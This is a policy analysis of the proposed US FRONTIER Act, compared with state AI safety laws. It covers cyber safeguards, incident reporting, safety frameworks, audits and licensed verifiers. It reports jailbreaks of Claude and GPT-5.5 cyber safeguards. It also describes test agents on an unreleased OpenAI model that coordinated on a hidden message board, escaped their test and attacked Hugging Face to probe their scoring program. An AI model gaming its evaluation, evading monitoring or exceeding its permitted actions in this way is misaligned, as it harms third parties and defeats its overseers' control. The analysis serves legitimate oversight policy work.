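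Determined attackers can also get round refusals. In Anthropic's account, the spies told Claude they worked for a security company and were carrying out authorised tests. When the UK institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took about six hours to find a method that defeated the model's cyber safeguards on every malicious request they tried. A law that required refusals without requiring anyone to test them would achieve little.

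Under vetted access, the developer checks who customers are and what systems they are responsible for, then allows approved customers to use advanced cyber functions that it blocks for everyone else. OpenAI began such a programme in February 2026. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the model's full abilities to a small group of testers and planned to admit more users through a programme called Daybreak.

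Checking identities makes filtering much easier, because criminals should make up a much smaller share of approved users. It also creates a record that investigators can follow. But an approved user's account can be stolen, and approval can favour the organisations that need help least. A bank can produce contracts and certificates, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may have neither. Nationality is another possible test, but it is crude. In June the federal government used an export-control order to bar non-citizens from Mythos and a related model, which would have excluded foreign researchers who report flaws to American companies.

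Staged release gives defenders a model first, so they have time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic did this with Mythos, at first limiting access to about a dozen partners and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The approach depends on participants keeping the model secure, and Bloomberg reported within weeks that a few unauthorised people had reached Mythos through a contractor's systems.

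A voluntary delay is less useful when competitors release similar models. About three weeks after the first Mythos results, the UK institute reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step attack, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had already released that model to its paying customers, so Anthropic's partners had a short head start over people with access to a somewhat weaker rival. This is a good reason to put staged release in a federal law, which could require the same delay from every frontier developer whose model reached a specified level of cyber capability. The law would still not stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights of a comparable model.

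The July text requires none of these safeguards by name, and it does not clearly let the Under Secretary prescribe one through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

One provision in the version the U.S. House of Representatives published does suit staged release. A developer normally has to publish a report on a new model by the time the model is deployed. If the developer deploys it under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it can send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publication until the wider release. The government would learn of a model like Mythos before attackers knew what it could do.

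Of the three, vetted access seems the best candidate for a federal requirement, at least for models near OpenAI's Critical level. Inspectors can test it by applying under false identities and counting how often the developer approves them, much as the DNA screening bill's auditors would place test orders. Staged release is more useful for a model far ahead of its rivals than for the fifth model to reach the same level, so a fixed waiting period for all of them would delay some releases for little benefit. Refusals would have to continue under either system, because most users will never apply for approval.

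### When an outage counts as a catastrophe

Two past outages, neither of them an attack, show how hard it can be to apply the July text's casualty and damage limits to infrastructure. Each also indicates how much harm a successful attack on the same systems might do.

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio cut electricity to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. An official US-Canadian task force cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost to the United States. The Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated $6.4 billion, including $4.2 billion in lost income for workers and investors and $1 billion to $2 billion in costs to utilities. Lost or spoiled goods, which most clearly count as lost property, accounted for $380 million to $940 million.

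If a model had caused the blackout, the spoiled goods alone would fall just short of the $1 billion limit, so the government would have to show that enough of the utilities' costs came from damaged equipment to make up the difference. Whether the deaths would reach the limit of 50 depends on how they are counted. News reports commonly attributed about 11 deaths to the blackout, but *Lights Out* (2012), by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, compared mortality in New York City with its normal level and estimated about 90 additional deaths. A court might also demand the names of the people who died because of the blackout, which a statistical estimate cannot provide.

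The second case is the failure of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Nearly all of that was lost business and the cost of recovery. The computers worked again after technicians removed the faulty file, so an attack with the same effects might count as causing very little property damage under the July text.

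California's vetoed SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. Its dollar threshold was half the July text's, and it did not limit "damage" to property. It also covered a series of attacks, so attacks by one person that caused $100 million in damage at each of six power companies could meet the threshold. Under the July text, a developer could argue that these were six separate incidents.

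SB 1047 required the model to provide precise instructions, a stricter test than the material contribution required by the July federal text. A model that found a flaw but left the attacker to work out how to exploit it might meet the federal test but not the Californian one. The later state laws dropped both the separate infrastructure clause and the lower figure.

The table assumes that a model carried out an attack with the same effects as each outage and without meaningful human oversight.

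| Text | What it counts | An attack like the 2003 blackout | An attack like the 2024 computer failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure | Probably covered | Probably covered |
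| Latta amendment, June 2026 | Disruption likely to have a significant national effect | Covered | Probably covered |

The November revision of the FRONTIER Act instead makes incidents affecting critical infrastructure reportable. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* emphasises that under the July text, a developer must report theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model and certain kinds of deception by a model even if nobody has been harmed. None of these categories clearly covers a customer who shuts down a hospital network using a working model that is under the customer's control. That attack is reportable under the July text only if its harm reaches the catastrophic level. The revision would also cover smaller attacks, but its full text is needed to determine how serious an incident must be and which definition of infrastructure applies.

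A lower threshold makes sense for reporting smaller incidents, because a report burdens a developer much less than an order to withdraw a model. The sponsors could also measure disruption directly instead of converting it into property damage. Telephone companies already have to report certain outages to the Federal Communications Commission if the outages last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect 900,000 user-minutes (30,000 users for half an hour). Electricity companies report to the Department of Energy when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour. A frontier law could use similar measures, with much higher thresholds for any rule that allows the government to restrict a model.

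The EU requires developers to report infrastructure disruption only if it is "irreversible", a word American drafters should avoid. Engineers restored most of the power within about two days of the 2003 Northeast blackout, so a developer could argue that a similar blackout was reversible and did not have to be reported.

### What infrastructure operators already have to report

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the country's largest fuel pipeline for five days. The law requires infrastructure operators to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

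These duties apply only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the rule is more than a year late. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA missed its legal deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026. CISA then missed its September target and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect early in 2027. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

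The rule would apply far more widely than any frontier bill. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) repeats CISA's estimate that its April 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. In the 16 sectors, the proposal includes companies too large to count as small businesses, and certain others, such as some hospitals and defence contractors, whatever their size. Companies complained about the breadth, and the final version may be narrower. Covered organisations would have to keep records of an incident for two years, and CISA could subpoena information from those that failed to report.

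An incident must also be substantial, which the proposal defines as a serious loss of data or access to systems, a serious effect on safety, a major interruption of business or a serious breach through a supplier. The proposal sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. Both outages described above would probably have been serious enough, but CIRCIA concerns incidents that happen without lawful authority, so it is unclear whether an accident such as CrowdStrike's update would count.

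A federal safety floor for frontier AI would add information that infrastructure operators do not have. A hospital whose computers stop working can describe the damage but usually cannot tell whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. The developer may find the attacker's requests in its records without knowing whether the attack succeeded. Officials who received reports from both could match them, warn other hospitals and ask the developer to close the attacker's account.

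The July text does not make that likely. Developers would report to the Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, while operators report to CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The reporting section lets state attorneys general request copies but does not require Commerce to share anything with CISA. It restricts the reports to staff with a specific need to know, which could include CISA's analysts if someone consults them. Requiring the two agencies to exchange reports on infrastructure attacks would take one sentence in the bill and solve most of this problem. The agencies would also need a common vocabulary. They could use the one in the reporting form that CISA introduced on 9 November, which is based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

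Some companies would have to report under both laws. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a frontier developer could itself be an infrastructure operator. If thieves broke into its servers and copied a model's weights, it might have to report separately to CISA and Commerce within 72 hours. CIRCIA allows an organisation to skip the CISA report if it has given substantially the same information to another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. Developers would benefit only if Commerce and CISA signed such an agreement.

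Other reporting duties would remain. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, defence contractors with security clearances must report incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and public companies must tell investors about an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A frontier law with its own definitions and its own recipient for reports would make that work harder.

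Voluntary sharing matters too, because companies often see signs of an attack before anything reportable happens. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share such signs with the government or each other. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended that law through fiscal year 2035.

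Neither reporting law requires an operator to protect its systems. Large electricity companies must meet federal security standards, but water utilities have few comparable duties. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction that October after several states and two water industry groups challenged it in court. A safety floor for frontier AI could delay an attacker's access to a powerful model, but small utilities would still need money and technical help to replace equipment that is easy to attack.

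## What developers would have to publish and report

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave most choices about safeguards to the companies that build frontier models. It would require them to publish and follow a safety framework, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the government. California has imposed much the same duties since January 2026, so the case for a federal law depends partly on what it would add.

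### The safety framework

Only developers in the upper two tiers would have to write a framework. A company would have to publish it within one year of enactment or within 90 days of first counting as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The version the U.S. House of Representatives published also requires the company to comply with its framework, whether or not a breach causes harm.

The framework has to explain how the developer:

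- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests its models against them;
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
- brings in outsiders to check the risks and the safeguards;
- protects unpublished weights from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- draws on accepted standards, assigns responsibility within the company and keeps the framework up to date.

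California's SB 53 has a very similar list but also requires developers to describe how they apply safeguards when tests reveal a danger, and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The July list refers to "such mitigation" without first requiring any. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols that includes mitigating risk. It still needs fixing, because the Under Secretary's minimum requirements only have to address the listed items.

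A developer would have to review its framework every year and could change it at any time. If the change was significant, the developer would have 30 days to publish a justification. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that gives novices serious help with a pathogen. It could drop the promise on 1 June, release such a model on 2 June and publish its justification on 1 July. Only the minimum requirements or an emergency order against the model could prevent the release.

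### The report on each new model

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover practical matters such as supported languages, intended uses and how to contact the company. It would also cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part in them.

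A small developer's report could leave out the risk information, including anything about weapons or cyberattacks, and still comply with the July text. The text requires assessments conducted "pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", but companies in the lowest tier don't have to write a framework. SB 53 is more explicit, requiring the risk information only from large developers.

Leading companies already publish such reports, which they call system cards or model cards, but some have been late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. The July text would make a late report an offence, but it also excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate a model.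 A company could describe a public preview as an evaluation to claim this exclusion. That argument would be weak if millions of people were using the preview for ordinary work, but the Under Secretary would do well to rule it out in advance.

A model that only the developer's own staff use would not need a public report, because deployment means making the model available to someone else. Large developers would instead send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 has the same arrangement with California's Office of Emergency Services. If a company finished a model in January, used it internally to write software and released it in October, officials might receive three summaries before the company published a report. Neither law requires the company to complete an assessment before it starts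 using the model.

Developers could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The July text also lets them redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which SB 53 does not list. A detailed account of a filter would help people evade it, but a company could use this provision to remove most of what makes a framework worth reading. Both texts require the company to describe and justify each redaction and to keep the redacted information for five years. Only the July text also requires the company to send the government an unredacted copy.

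The bill bans statements that a developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, but only in model reports. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in a framework or an interview. Lying to a federal agency is already a federal crime, so the gap in the July text mainly concerns what companies tell the public.

### Critical safety incidents

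Developers in all three tiers would have to report critical safety incidents. The July text lists four kinds: theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them; loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and a model deceiving its developer. Deception counts only if the model was trying to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

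The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state definitions are narrower because they generally require actual harm. Under SB 53, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a leading model's weights and did nothing with them for a year, the developer would not have to tell California, but the July text would require it to tell the Under Secretary. The early report is much more useful because officials can still look for the thieves and warn likely targets.

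A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. The June draft of the Great American AI Act allowed 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The report would only have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the Under Secretary required by regulation. The reporting provisions give the Under Secretary no power to demand further documents, so a developer might not answer follow-up questions.

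Incident reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and from January 2028 Congress would get an annual account with the companies' names removed. Members of the public could also submit reports, but the Under Secretary would be required to review only those from developers.

### The federal texts and the state laws compared

The November revision's row is mostly empty because its full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

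| Text | Scope | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum civil penalty | Power to set framework content | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10^26 operations; frameworks from developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | 72 hours | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues | Yes, with rules due in 180 days | Not enacted; frameworks due a year after enactment |
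| FRONTIER Act, November revision | More kinds of incident, and duties on self-improving AI | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Not enacted |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Some | 1 January 2027 |
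| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, plus outside audits | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | No | Probably 1 January 2027, the state's default for laws passed by the end of May |

The maximum penalties are hard to compare. If a developer published its framework 60 days late, the July text would allow a fine of up to $60 million, while a California court might treat the delay as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. But the state laws do not clearly say how to count a continuing violation, so the Future of Privacy Forum thinks a state could allege several violations in one day. California's fines also apply only to large developers, while those in the July text would apply to companies in every tier.

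According to CSIS, the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does. For companies that already published frameworks and model cards, the main effect of SB 53 is that they can no longer quietly stop publishing them or ignore what they have published.

After 11 months, there is little public evidence of how well SB 53 works. The clearest dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cyber capability. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous.

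No public enforcement action against OpenAI or anyone else appears to have followed. That could mean that companies are complying, that California's attorney general is settling problems privately, or that nobody is checking closely. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, and it will not name companies.

### xAI and the power to set minimum content

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it handles each item on the list, but it doesn't require the description to be detailed or the method to be good. The usual example is xAI, whose framework Bullock (2026) calls "barebones" in *Congress Should Do Something*. He says it covers the company's practices in cursory and general terms, and he sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail in its competitors' frameworks.

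A company could write that it "tests models for biological risks and applies appropriate safeguards". Another could write that if novices with access to a model complete a specified laboratory task at twice the rate of novices without it, the company will withhold the model until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying and failing to defeat the safeguards. Both statements tell the public how a company handles biological risk, but being specific exposes the second company to fines. Nobody could prove that the first company had broken its promise, because almost any safeguard could be called appropriate.

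The Under Secretary's minimum requirements under the July text could correct this by making every large developer state which test it uses for each danger, what result triggers action, how strong the safeguards must then be, and who makes the final decision. xAI would have to answer the same questions as Anthropic or OpenAI, and then comply with its answers.

A useful minimum requirement would address persistent users as well as set a numerical standard. Under xAI's voluntary framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test. A model that met this standard could still answer 4 percent of them. If its refusals varied independently between attempts, someone who rephrased a request 20 times would have a 56 percent chance of getting an answer.

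The July text gives the Under Secretary less control over model reports than the June draft did. According to Bullock, the June draft allowed regulations on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of both frameworks and model reports. For reports, the July text mentions only "approaches, formats, and procedures". A company with a detailed framework could still publish thin test results, and a lawyer could argue that the power to regulate format doesn't include the power to require more detail.

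Illinois has given no agency explicit power to write rules for SB 315. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He also argues that the federal government needs to start building expertise now, because it would have to take over if AI became a serious national security problem, and an agency cannot acquire that expertise in a few months. That argument holds even if the first federal rules add little to the state laws.

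The Commerce Department might not use the power well. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns, and under the July text he would appoint the Under Secretary. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gives the new office no money and no authority to hire staff. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the office would have until 28 August to hire experts, propose requirements, consider public comments and issue a final rule. Developers' frameworks would be due the following March even if the rule was late, in which case they could be as short as xAI's. CISA's overdue rule on cyber incidents suggests that the delay could be long.

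Detailed requirements could also be challenged as unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it found that the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial questions. Rules about reporting test results and security procedures should be easier to defend because that information is more factual. A rule that made a company say how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe would be more open to challenge.

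### Would the Hugging Face intrusion have been reportable?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. The agents were in an internal test of hacking ability and ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

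METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, which METR concluded was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

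Under the July text, OpenAI would probably have had to report this as a loss of control. The reporting duty covers unreleased models and requires no injury or minimum damage. The exception for tests applies only to deception. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control, because it had told the models to attempt advanced hacking and they did. But it had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company, so the government would have the better argument. A dispute would still be possible because the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

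The 72 hours would have started by 20 July, when OpenAI had good reason to believe that its agents were responsible. By 23 July, the day the bill was introduced, OpenAI would have had to report to the Under Secretary and any state attorneys general who had opted in. It would have had to call the police within 24 hours only if it had reason to think that somebody might die or suffer serious physical injury.

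California's SB 53 was in force at the time but probably did not require a report. Nobody was injured, so the intrusion was not a reportable loss of control. It could still have been reportable as deception if the agents used their message board to hide from OpenAI's monitoring and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have had 15 days, until 4 August, to tell the Office of Emergency Services. But coordinating through an unauthorised channel is not necessarily deception. OpenAI might also have had to mention the incident in its next quarterly summary on internal use, if it had assessed the incident as part of the catastrophic risk from that use.

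New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect. Under them, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report to New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois officials, but only if the incident met the laws' definitions. Those definitions also require harm in most cases, so OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on the deception clause or on whether Hugging Face's losses counted as harm.

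The rival AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the intrusion either. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it excludes tests such as the one in which the attack began, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The November revision would make the answer clearer and might bring the deadline forward. It adds near misses to the reportable incidents, which should cover agents that escape from a test environment even if somebody stops them before they reach another company. OpenAI would then have little to gain from arguing about the meaning of "loss of control". The revision also covers deception of developers, but the bill text will determine whether it keeps the July text's condition that deception must show materially greater catastrophic risk. Without that condition, the hidden messages could be reportable by themselves.

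The revision's most important addition covers incidents that a developer should have known about. Under the July text, a company that monitors its agents poorly learns of fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. Under the revision, the government could argue that OpenAI should have noticed by 13 July, when the attack ended, that 700 agents were attacking another company. If the 72 hours ran from that date, the report would have been due on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out what had happened. Investigators might judge the company too harshly in hindsight, since no team of people could read 70,000 messages in a weekend. But it is reasonable to expect a developer running 1,200 agents at once to monitor them with software.

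Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the July bill, said in the release reproduced by Capitol Releases that this was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The July text would not have made the incident public, because OpenAI's report would have been confidential. Its reporting provisions also don't require a developer to tell the victim. Hugging Face spent several days investigating an attack without knowing its source, and a duty to warn affected organisations promptly would have helped it more than a report to the federal government.

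A report also comes too late to prevent the incident it describes. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another co-sponsor, responded to the intrusion by seeking new provisions on containing models. These would fit naturally in the framework list, which covers protecting weights from outsiders but has no item on keeping a model inside its test environment.

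### Does disclosure reduce risk?

Disclosure has unusually broad support. Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates favour it. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Supporters expect companies to be more careful when outsiders can compare their promises and courts can enforce them.

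Research on other industries gives this view some support. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), compared US states before and after they required companies to tell customers about stolen data. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 percent.

Other results have not held up under re-analysis. A 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent after Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data and found no good evidence of an effect. A salmonella outbreak before the grading began had made the later decline look like a result of the grades.

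These comparisons probably make AI disclosure look more effective than it would be. Diners can choose another restaurant and customers can freeze their credit, but few people choose a chatbot based on how well it refuses to help with terrorist attacks. The people most at risk from a biological attack may never use the model at all. So AI disclosure has to work mainly through officials, investors, insurers, journalists and the companies' own employees.

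The most serious objection is that these laws could make companies promise less. Before SB 53, a developer could announce an ambitious safety policy and fall short of it without breaking the law. Now each specific promise creates a risk of fines, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write "may", "generally" and "where appropriate". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a warning, because OpenAI's defence rested on the ambiguity of its own document. If every company responds this way, the public will have less information than it had under the voluntary system, even though companies will publish more documents.

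Minimum content requirements are a good reply to this objection, but only if somebody writes and enforces them. Once every large developer has to state its tests and limits, it can no longer protect itself by being vague. SB 53 has no such requirements, so the objection applies much more strongly to it than to a well-run version of the federal bill. Even under that version, a company could openly choose a dangerous limit and comply with it. To prevent this, the minimum requirements would have to restrict which limits a company can choose, and the law would then do more than require disclosure.

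Josh Gottheimer would go further and have the government review models before release. According to MeriTalk, his American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a covered model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could proceed if the agency missed its deadline. Unlike a published report, this review can stop a dangerous release. However, it depends on a few officials spotting the danger within 60 days, while outside researchers can study a published report indefinitely. The two approaches would work well together because reviewers could check the model against a detailed framework.

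Incident reporting is more likely than publication to reduce risk, because the reports go to people who can act on them. Aviation offers the best model. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The July text offers developers no such protection. A company that reports a loss of control may be giving a state attorney general evidence that it broke its own framework. The 72-hour deadline and daily fines discourage concealment only when someone else is likely to discover the incident.

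The person who reports a violation or hidden incident will often be an employee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July text for giving whistleblowers no route for reporting violations. An engineer could report a hidden incident through the channel open to the public, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it. California and Illinois protect such employees, and the June draft would have protected those who reported violations of federal law. Bullock would extend that protection to employees who warn of serious dangers that break no law. This matters because a developer can comply fully with a weak framework and still build something dangerous.

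## Outside audits, corrective orders and emergency powers

A developer that writes its own safety framework has an interest in reporting that it follows the framework and that the framework works. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have outside assessors check both claims, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model in an emergency. Short of an emergency, however, a company could carry on without fixing safeguards that an assessor had found inadequate.

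### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

Developers in the upper two tiers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. In the version the U.S. House of Representatives published, the auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must open its records, systems and staff to the auditor, though it may require inspections to take place at its offices and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

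A company in the top tier would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO judges whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the company's own staff use. At least every six months, it reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it.

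Suppose a company's framework promises to test every model for biological risk with 20 written questions, and the company does so. An auditor would find full compliance, but an IVO could conclude that 20 questions are far too few. King compares the audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the IVO's work to judging whether the argument is sound.

The annual audit closely resembles that of Illinois's SB 315, the only one of the three state laws that requires audits. Bullock expects the Illinois audits to decline in quality because the statute requires competent auditors who follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to define those standards. Auditors would then compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and only the fear of a later lawsuit would restrain them.

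Bullock was comparing Illinois with the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which had a licensing system, but his criticism also applies to the July text's annual audit. The wording is nearly the same, and the Under Secretary's power to set minimum requirements for assessments covers only the work of IVOs. AI safety auditing has nothing comparable to the detailed professional standards that took decades to develop in financial auditing, so "generally accepted" would mean little at first.

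An audit of this kind is also limited in scope. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, which includes a similar annual audit. She points out that checking a company against its own framework does not establish whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. The July text lets auditors see unredacted documents but does not require them to assess the redactions. The Under Secretary can review a redaction in an IVO's report if a federal or state attorney general considers it too broad.

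IVO assessments could take years to begin. A top-tier company would have to retain an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients, so the duty would never start if no IVO were licensed. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first licence came a year later, a developer could wait until March 2029 to sign a contract and until that autumn for its first report.

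### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. But the standard is very hard to apply, and a literal reading could permit enormous risks.

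Suppose the public gains $50 billion a year from a popular model. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.7 million. At that value, the model's benefits would outweigh up to about 3,650 expected deaths a year (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). The model would pass a cost-benefit test even if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 3.6 million people. A specialist model worth $100 million a year would fail at eight expected deaths a year.

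The calculation favours whichever model earns its users the most money, and it depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If assessors put the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the expected annual toll is between 10 and 10,000 deaths. The popular model passes easily at the low end and fails badly at the high end. The laboratory trial of novices also produced a wide range of estimates, so assessors should not expect experiments to settle the matter soon.

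The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, but the practical question is usually whether to add a safeguard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that negligence law requires a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A $20 million safeguard that prevents five expected deaths, worth about $68 million on the figure above, would easily meet that test. The July text would not require it from a company whose benefits already exceed its risks.

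The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a medicine, but clinical trials measure both. The patients who face the side effects are the people the medicine is meant to help, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

An open standard will not become obsolete when models change. The Under Secretary could make it more usable by requiring IVOs to publish a range for each probability and to count only benefits that people could not get from a safer model. Setting a fixed limit on risk, regardless of the benefits, would probably require changing the definition.

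### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The IVO system comes from the idea of regulatory markets, which King traces to an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. AI companies must use one of them, and the regulators compete to find better ways to reach those outcomes. A private body can pay engineers more than a federal agency can, and it can revise a test without a long rule-making process.

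The July text lets each developer choose its IVO, so an IVO's customers are the companies it assesses. A developer may not want a strict assessor, though King is right that none wants a slow, incompetent or expensive one. The market would also be tiny, since Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. An IVO that served all five equally would lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them.

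King replies that a careless or biased IVO would lose its licence. Under the July text, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified turn out not to meet the adequacy standard. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer failed to act. IVOs therefore have good reason to report weaknesses, and perhaps to recommend more than is necessary.

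Revoking a licence is harder when few firms can do the work. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of Enron, only four large accounting firms were left to audit most big American companies. This made regulators reluctant to risk losing another. If there were only two or three IVOs, an Under Secretary could face the same problem. The July text requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence from industry.

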